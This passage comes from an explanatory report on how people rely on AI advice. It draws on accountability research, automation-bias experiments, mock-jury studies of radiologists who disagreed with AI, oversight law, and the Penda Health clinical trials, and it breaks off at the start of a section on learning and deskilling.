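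Adding advisers is another option. Tsuchiya and Baba showed 348 people AI predictions about income, reoffending and whether two people would want a second date. The predictions came from one, three or five advisers, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers led to more accurate decisions than one, but five were no better than three. When all the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

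As with a model that repeats the doctor's answer, agreement between AI advisers is weaker evidence when they aren't independent. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be right about 93% of the time when they all agree. If they are three copies of one model, the figure stays near 70%. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers learned from the same 500 cases, so their figure was probably in between. An organisation can find its own figure by counting how often its advisers were right in past cases where they agreed. It could then show staff that figure next to the advice.

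## Deciding who answers for the outcome

A doctor may follow an AI model's advice because it is probably right, or because following it is safer for the doctor if the patient later sues. Better figures on the model's accuracy can correct misplaced trust, but they do little to reduce fear of blame. That fear depends on who has to answer for the outcome, to whom and for what.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from countries that aren't. Some evidence fits both kinds of country, so all three will make mistakes however hard their bosses press them, but the pressure changes which mistakes they make. An analyst who expects to be ruined by a missed weapons programme will raise many false alarms, and one who expects trouble for false alarms will miss more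 programmes. Similarly, a parole board that has just been through a scandal may refuse more prisoners without getting any better at picking out the dangerous ones.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Process accountability means explaining how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. Psychologists have compared the two for decades, and *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the early work. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that the experiments mostly favour process accountability. People who expect to explain their method give better calibrated probabilities, search for information more thoroughly and are less inclined to keep investing in a failing plan. One proposed reason is stress, since people who have to explain their method can protect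 themselves by thinking carefully, but this isn't enough when they are judged on a result that depends partly on luck.

Who will hear the explanation also matters. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes three ways people cope. If they know what their audience thinks and have no earlier position to protect, they move towards the audience's view, which takes little effort. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they consider several sides and look for holes in their own argument. If they have already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they said. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify anything they have already said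 or done.

Few workplaces meet those conditions. If the head of a hospital department campaigned for the new AI tool and now reads every explanation for rejecting its advice, the staff know what their audience thinks. Patil and colleagues make a similar criticism of the experiments. Participants usually did not know which methods their evaluator approved of, so they had to think broadly. Employees generally do know, because the approved method is in the protocol, and they may follow a bad protocol because nobody will blame them for it. Once the approved method is to consult the score, process accountability could easily lead staff to agree with the score instead of thinking about the case.

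The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. Across the three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), it consistently improved judgement on simple tasks, where each fact counts separately towards the answer. It did not have this advantage on complex tasks, where the meaning of one fact depends on the others. Many medical decisions are complex in this way. For example, low blood pressure usually calls for fluid, but this is less clear when the patient has a weak heart.

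Holding people accountable for outcomes can make them less likely to follow a formula. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen, in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a simple rule the researchers had given them. Patil and colleagues take this to suggest that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. The record of formulas against human judgement suggests a gloomier reading, in which people who expect personal blame for each case may feel they have to find exceptions to the rule.

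Holding people accountable for both accuracy and method may work better than either alone. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy, their method or both. Those who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for method, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for accuracy. But forecasters face many questions with clear answers, whereas a parole board learns whether prisoners reoffend after release only if it releases them. This problem, known as selective labels, means that a member who refuses everyone has no recorded mistakes. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar weakness of outcome measures at the food company H. J. Heinz, where managers whose bonuses depended on rising earnings produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying early for services. In decisions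 with selective labels, it therefore makes sense to judge single cases by method and to use outcomes only for large groups of cases that a statistician has made comparable.

### Whether answerable people check the machine

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how readily people obey a machine when nobody holds them to account. Eighty students flew simulated aircraft, keeping a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when to act. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and the gauges and map never did. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. It also failed to mention six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

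The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. A survey of their trust would therefore have suggested healthy scepticism, even though they followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a remedy by making some participants in a similar task answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a compatible result from 52 students who had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated battle. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time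 than with one that was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among those who had to answer for their performance.

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which following the automation could lead them into error. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may simply have been more careful people. Most likely, airline pilots have had a reason to check since training, while students in a laboratory have none until someone gives them one. Judges and doctors probably resemble the pilots, so requiring another signature from them may have little effect.

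Checking also requires something to check against. The students could look at a gauge, but a bail judge who doubts a risk score has only other uncertain evidence. Accountability can at most make the judge examine that evidence.

### What jurors think of a doctor who overruled the AI

Doctors also answer to courts, and Michael Bernstein and colleagues have studied what happens there when a radiologist and an AI system disagree. Researchers can't yet learn much from real cases, because most malpractice claims settle in private and the rest take years. The team therefore described invented lawsuits to members of the public and asked them to decide as jurors would.

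Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people read about two radiologists, one who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told each person about the AI.

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
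|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 78.7% of jurors ruled against the radiologist in the chest case when the AI had found the cancer, and that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Jurors were much more likely to rule against a radiologist whom the AI had contradicted. The AI's agreement had a smaller effect, and with about 260 people per group, the difference between 56% and 50% could be chance. Agreement clearly helped the radiologist only when jurors knew that the AI sometimes missed bleeds too.

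Error rates should matter even more when a doctor dismisses an alarm. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a bleed. It flags 45 of those and 95 of the 950 normal scans. Of its 140 alarms, 95 (68%) are false, so a radiologist should find no bleed in most of the flagged scans. But patients don't sue over correct dismissals, so juries see only the ones that went wrong. Jurors who aren't told the error rate can easily assume that the radiologist ignored a reliable warning.

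The team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026 as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist used the AI. In it, 282 people read about a patient with signs of a stroke whose scan the AI correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. In both versions, the radiologist found no bleeding, the patient received a blood-thinning drug, and irreversible brain damage followed. After one reading, 106 of 142 people (nearly 75%) said the radiologist had not met the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two.

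The 22-point gap is too large for chance, although the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when nobody mentioned AI, so reading twice seems to remove the penalty for contradicting the AI without making jurors more lenient than they would have been before AI. The experiment can't show why, because the radiologist who read twice both took more trouble over the patient and formed a view before the AI could influence it, and jurors may have valued either. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

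The participants answered online as individuals, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, and the percentages would surely differ in a real court. The direction of the difference is harder to dismiss, because lawyers settling a claim have to guess what a jury would do. A lower risk of losing a lawsuit also doesn't mean better care. The invented patient suffered the same brain damage whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice, and whether reading it before consulting the AI improves accuracy depends on how good the AI is.

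### How liability pushes people towards the machine

When a radiologist thinks an alarm is probably false, acting on it is still the safer choice for the radiologist, even in many cases where it is worse for the patient. Ordering another scan causes the patient some worry and costs the health system some money, but it rarely leads to a lawsuit. Dismissing the alarm avoids the worry and expense if the radiologist is right, but the radiologist gets no credit. If the radiologist is wrong, a jury could see the alarm in the record.

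Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes this argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and adds that follow-up tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein fears more "defensive medicine", meaning care that protects the doctor. If doctors start accepting nearly every alarm after a lawsuit, an organisation could mistake the rising acceptance rate for growing trust in the tool, though the doctors' opinion of it may not have changed.

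The public tends to blame the person nearest the decision. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found in 2025 that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that bought the technology or the regulators. The researchers attribute this to the control that a human operator appears to have. Experiments on warning systems suggest that managers also overestimate how much users contribute when a capable system largely determines the outcome, and so blame users who were right to trust it.

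On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy calling for laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician. The article adds that the association wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

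Protecting refusals would remove the penalty that the mock jurors imposed, but complete protection would also cover a doctor who dismissed the alarm without opening the scan. Under a narrower rule, disagreeing with an AI would not in itself be evidence of negligence, and courts would decide whether the doctor examined the patient properly. The term "defective" also needs a clearer definition. An AI that misses one bleed in ten, the rate given in its documentation, may not be legally defective, but someone would still have to bear the harm from its misses. The proposal on performance data has the best evidence, because jurors who knew the error rates judged radiologists less harshly.

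### A score as cover

Blame works differently in bail, where a judge may make the news for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but not for jailing someone needlessly. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter for a while after a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though a different judge had usually released that defendant.

A lenient recommendation can change who gets the blame. After studying Kentucky's bail reform, the economist Alex Albright tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it, using the fact that judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations led to more lenient decisions in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to reputational cover, because a judge who followed the official recommendation can share the blame for a visible mistake. The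 data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a judge might also treat a recommendation as information about what colleagues or the legislature consider reasonable.

This kind of cover may do some good. If a judge believes a defendant is safe to release and holds back only for fear of headlines, a recommendation that makes release defensible brings the decision closer to the judge's own view. But a high score also protects a judge who wants to jail someone for poor reasons. The score then has no influence on the decision and only makes it harder to challenge.

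A decision that agrees with the score doesn't show whether the score persuaded the judge or the judge had already decided. Written reasons provide more evidence. Suppose a judge mentions the score in 80% of the decisions that agree with it and 10% of those that don't. That would be odd if the judge weighed the score every time, because rejecting a score usually takes more explanation than accepting it. Timing is another clue, for example if staff open the score only after drafting the decision.

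Conversational models make it easier to get advice that protects a caseworker from blame, because a caseworker who dislikes the first answer can rephrase the question until the model gives the one they want. The file may then contain only the last answer. An office that allows such models should keep every question and reply about a case, in order.

### What the law asks of the human in charge

Lawmakers mostly respond to these worries by requiring a human to stay in charge. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one of the most detailed versions of this requirement. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some that assess claims for public benefits, sort emergency patients by urgency, or help judges interpret facts and law. The builder must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret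 its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Buyers should check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

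American states are writing narrower rules for health insurers that use AI to decide whether to pay for treatment. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* compares bills from early 2026. Pennsylvania's would have a healthcare provider review the patient's records, document the assessment and exercise judgement independent of the AI before refusing cover. Oklahoma's would require a qualified person to review each decision, but would not require independent judgement or forbid the reviewer from relying on the AI's output. A reviewer who clicked "approve" on 300 claims in a working day, about 90 seconds each, could satisfy Oklahoma's rule.

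In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, compared 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He argued that most of the policies assume people will notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes. The research suggests that people do this badly, so the policies give little protection. They may also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool, and frontline workers then take the blame for failures that began with the vendor or the agency. Green argued that agencies should justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they deploy the algorithm.

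The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County and the experienced doctors in the sepsis experiment caught some bad advice, so the skill exists in some settings. A human in charge can also serve purposes other than accuracy. A family that loses its benefits may want someone who can hear its side and has the power to change the decision. And a signature alone doesn't satisfy a rule like Pennsylvania's, which requires an independent review and a record of it.

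These replies limit Green's argument without defeating it. The screeners and the doctors had information and training that a claims reviewer with 90 seconds lacks. Someone who can listen to a family but never changes a decision gives the family little. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no share of errors they must catch, so a system could comply on paper while its overseers miss most of its mistakes. The Catalan prison officials could change any risk rating but hardly ever did. Green's demand for evidence is fair, and an organisation can meet it by planting a few known errors among old cases and counting how many its overseers find.

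### Recording a first judgement without trapping people in it

To measure what people add to the model, an organisation needs them to write a short, time-stamped note of their judgement before they see the advice. The same note makes it harder to use a score to avoid responsibility. If real juries resemble the mock ones, it may also help a doctor who disagreed with the AI and turned out to be wrong. A note such as "Probably no bleed, 5% chance" takes a few seconds to write, and a hospital could reserve complete double readings for scans where a mistake would be worst.

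Recording a first judgement can also do harm. People tend to defend a position they have committed to, so a doctor whose first answer goes on a scorecard has a reason to reject good advice. It is better to treat the first judgement as provisional and let people change it without explanation. Managers can study first judgements across the whole staff and leave individual ones out of performance reviews.

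### Reasons and reviews that don't punish disagreement

Many systems ask for a written reason only when someone departs from the recommendation, and some also require a supervisor's approval, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, disagrees with the model about 5 of them, and needs four minutes to fill in each form. Agreeing every time would save 20 minutes a day. On a busy ward, that is a strong reason to agree that has nothing to do with the patients.

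One solution is to ask staff for a single line about every case, whether or not they agreed with the tool, and a fuller explanation for a random quarter of them. Staff would still write about five fuller explanations a day, but disagreeing would no longer add to that number. The single lines can also serve as the log of override reasons described earlier. Patil and colleagues note that people may react differently to "justify your views" and "help us to understand why you see things as you do", though researchers have yet to measure most such effects. The explanations should go to someone whose opinion of the tool the staff don't know, so not to the manager who bought it.

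Reviews should cover decisions in which staff agreed with the model as well as those in which they overrode it. Imagine 1,000 decisions in which staff override the model 100 times and are wrong in 20, and agree with it 900 times and are wrong in 90. A committee that reviews only overrides sees 20 of the 110 errors, and staff will learn that agreeing with the model is safer for them. If the committee also reviews 100 randomly chosen agreements, it should find about 10 more errors. It will learn more about the quality of the reasoning if it reads at least some files before knowing the outcome, because a careful decision can look careless once the patient has died.

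### Matching authority to responsibility

In October 2026 the American Medical Association also published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical work. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reports that it assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, but it is a more useful starting point than asking who signed the form. Some law is moving in the same direction. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, write that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves at the bedside.

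Applied to the radiology example, the framework's test might divide responsibility like this:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The AI misses far more bleeds than its published figures | The vendor, and the hospital if it never tested the AI on its own scans |
| The alarm is so sensitive that staff dismiss alarms in bulk | Whoever set the threshold |
| The radiologist has 90 seconds per scan | Whoever set the workload |
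| The radiologist dismissed the alarm without opening the scan | The radiologist |
| The radiologist read the scan carefully twice and was wrong | Perhaps nobody |

The last row is the hardest for a court or a hospital to accept, because the patient is just as badly hurt as in the other cases. A hospital can insure against such cases and compensate the patient without finding the radiologist careless.

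Designers should check whether anyone else in the table has responsibility without power. A nurse who must sign off an AI's dosing advice but can't change or delay the dose should not be the person who answers for it. A designer can test for this before launch by asking each person who will sign what they would do if they thought the advice was wrong, how long it would take, and whose permission they would need. If they could do nothing in the time available, either they should be given the authority to act or someone who has that authority should sign instead.

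## Testing the arrangement in live use and over time

Tests before launch can't show how staff will respond to an algorithm's advice on a busy shift, or how they will make decisions after months of using it. One of the most thorough live tests of a language model as an adviser took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no doctor to ask.

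Penda's adviser, AI Consult, comments on the officer's own plan. Each time the officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's model GPT-4o checks the notes so far. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers comments that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert appears for a serious problem, and the officer has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get comments, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

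### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, from January to April 2025. The paper counts 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. The table covers the main period, after a month in which officers got used to the tool. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

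| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied share of visits with an error, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 28 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 57% and 49% |

The raters worked only from visit notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes (a median of 600 characters against 490 by the end), so some of the improvement may be in how fully they recorded their work. The raters also often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29 when two of them judged whether the same visit contained an error. Such disagreement is usually more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and employed several of the authors, so a second study by independent researchers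 would be useful.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, officers who had it made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be chance. They left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues without the tool, whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. If Penda had judged the tool at that point, it would have concluded that the tool hardly worked. Penda then sped up the tool, appointed an officer in each clinic to coach the others, and sent officers their own rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

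Patients whose officer had the tool did not clearly do better. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

### Raw and adjusted results in the randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' health as the main measure. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

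Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and some officers saw far more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

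Suppose clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and most of the officers with the tool work at clinic A. This imbalance can reverse the result of a comparison between officers with and without the tool.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

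Patients do better with the tool in each clinic but worse overall, so Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjusted result is the better guide, but it is inconclusive because its margin of error runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher (odds ratios of 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures but omits that the actual count was slightly higher in the group with the tool.

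The notes improved again. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan. But when the researchers counted specific actions, they found no such gain. Among feverish patients, for example, officers with the tool made the correct antibiotic decision 42% of the time and those without it 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest saving was on antibiotics, where spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

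### What officers did after a serious warning

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. It must therefore have disapproved of at least 521 of the 805 responses that did not fully follow the advice, and probably more, since it is very unlikely to have disapproved of all 195 full acceptances.

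So officers were rejecting a lot of good advice. The panel worked from the notes, though, and an officer may have known more about the patient's situation. One officer in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A patient may also be unable to pay for the test that the model recommends. Such reasons probably don't explain all 521 cases, but only a log of override reasons could show how many they do.

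The trial measured the tool as officers used it, so it can't show how patients would have fared if officers had acted on most of the good warnings.

### Why better decisions need not show up in outcomes

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many common conditions seen in primary care clear up without treatment, so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

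The 2025 study's figures suggest how small the effect on treatment failures could be. With the tool, officers made about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one treatment error in 30 led to a treatment failure, failures would fall by 2.4 per 1,000, from about 20 to 17.6. A trial would need roughly 100,000 patients to detect that reliably, and more to allow for similarities between patients seen by the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a larger fall, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

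The trial also followed patients for only 14 days, so it could not measure benefits that take years to appear, such as the strokes prevented by treating high blood pressure. Patients' own reports can make bad care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate medicine sought more care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones, perhaps because people like to leave with a prescription.

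These findings don't prove that patients benefited in ways too small to detect. The tool may have mostly improved the notes. An organisation without 139,000 patients can help distinguish these possibilities by checking the diagnoses themselves. A second clinician could examine a random sample of patients on the same day without reading the first officer's record, and the organisation could compare how often the two diagnoses differ with and without the tool.

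### Four effects of repeated use

Neither AI Consult study lasted longer than about three months, and people can change a good deal over a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked for randomised trials of algorithmic advice published since 2023 in which people used the advice repeatedly. Only 51 of the 274 trials they included dealt with changes caused by repeated use.

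They separate four effects, each of which compares groups of people at the same point in time. Imagine that a hospital introduced a tool six months ago and now counts errors per 100 cases in four groups of doctors:

- doctors who have never had the tool make 12
- doctors who are using it for the first time make 9
- doctors who have had it throughout make 10
- doctors who had it until now and have just lost it make 14

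| Effect | Comparison | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never | 9 − 12 = −3 |
| Habituation | Use throughout against first use | 10 − 9 = +1 |
| Global | Use throughout against never | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Skilling | Just withdrawn against never | 14 − 12 = +2 |

The table counts errors, so a negative effect is an improvement. (Wang and Baiocchi count good outcomes, so their signs are reversed.) The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here −3 + 1 = −2. The tool still reduces errors after six months, but by a third less than it did at first. Doctors may have developed automation bias, or they may have started to ignore the tool. These numbers alone aren't enough to tell which, so someone has to look at which advice the doctors accept.

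The skilling effect matters whenever the tool is unavailable. If a computer failure has the same effect as withdrawing the tool, doctors make 14 errors per 100 cases during the failure and 10 the rest of the time. The hospital is then better off with the tool only if it works for more than half of all cases. Most systems easily meet that threshold, but a doctor who also works at a second hospital without the tool might not have it for half of their cases.

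If the tool had done harm at first and results had improved later, the remedy would be training on practice cases before anyone used it on patients. Penda's first months look a little like this, since the benefit grew with time. But Penda was also coaching its officers and repairing the tool, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from practice with the tool.

### A trial with staggered starts and stops

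To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that chance should decide when each person starts or stops using the tool. Some people have it throughout and some never do. With four months and eight groups, it looks like this:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in month 2 | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
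| Start in month 3 | – | – | Tool | Tool |
| Start in month 4 | – | – | – | Tool |
| Stop in month 2 | Tool | – | – | – |
| Stop in month 3 | Tool | Tool | – | – |
| Stop in month 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | – |

People who start in month 3 are first-time users, and those who stop that month have just lost the tool. The "always" group and those who stop in month 4 have had it throughout. The "never" group and those who start in month 4 have not had it by then. Comparing these four sets gives the four effects for month 3.

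The design needs many people because each comparison uses only some of them. In simulations where people gradually came to follow a tool more, it needed about 175 people to measure the average global effect more accurately than randomising individual cases when the change was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. A department with 40 doctors could run a simpler trial. It could randomly give half of them the tool for five months, then in the sixth month give it to some of the others and take it away from some of the first half. That month would include doctors who had kept the tool, lost it, just received it or never had it, though the estimates would be rough.

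The design also assumes that people don't influence one another and that the tool stays the same, but neither assumption is safe. One Penda officer wrote that better notes among users of AI Consult had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Where staff share an office, it may be better to randomise whole clinics. Conversational models are even harder to test because they may adapt to each user.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues may have had a related problem. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in its comparison group had probably just used AI Consult for eleven weeks. If they had learned from it, the comparison would understate its effect on officers who have never used it.

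### Why randomising case by case misleads

In 52 of the 274 trials, chance decided for each case whether the adviser appeared. This design is easy to organise, and each person serves as their own comparison. But because the same people decide cases with and without the tool, their decisions without it may already reflect their experience with it.

Suppose the doctors in the hospital example see the tool in a random half of their cases. If half the exposure produces half the change, they make 9.5 errors per 100 cases with the tool (halfway from 9 to 10) and 13 without it (halfway from 12 to 14). The trial would show 3.5 fewer errors with the tool, but giving doctors the tool throughout would prevent only 2. The trial overstates the benefit partly because using the tool made doctors more error-prone in the cases where they didn't have it.

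Case-by-case randomisation can also understate or overstate a score's effect on decisions because of how judges respond to seeing it only some of the time. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, suggest that such judges may ignore the score to stay consistent, and would give it more attention if they saw it every time. The trial then understates the effect. If a judge can only respond to so many high-risk warnings, the trial overstates it, because showing the score in every case would produce twice as many warnings as showing it in half. They simulated such behaviour with data from the Dane County trial, in which the judge saw the score in every second case. Changing the share of cases in which each simulated judge saw the score altered the measured effect by up to ten times for some groups of defendants and hardly at all for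 others. The simulation assumed these habits, so it does not show that the real judge had them. The trial's original researchers had tested for influence between cases and found none, but Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this kind, because it shuffled the order of cases while keeping the same share with a score.

### Do people lose skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen, and counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma when they worked without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found one in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system arrived, and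 in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was not randomised, so the patients whom doctors examined without the system, the season or the workload may have differed between the two periods.

Later studies were more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, discusses a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched procedures. Doctors' detection without the AI did not decline. Those who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better, while the others stayed about the same. The editorial notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

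*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
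| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, they performed almost the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, range 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors showed no clear gain or loss at any stage.

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who expect a machine to mark the growths may search less actively when they work without it, then return to their old habits once it is permanently removed. That explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the danger is greatest when doctors use the AI for some patients and not others, as they will in most hospitals.

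The Norwegian study had no doctors who never used the AI, so it can't isolate the AI's effect on skill. The less experienced doctors were, on average, 17 months further into the study by the last phase. They might have improved over that time without the AI, in which case an unchanged result would conceal a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

### Learning from a tool

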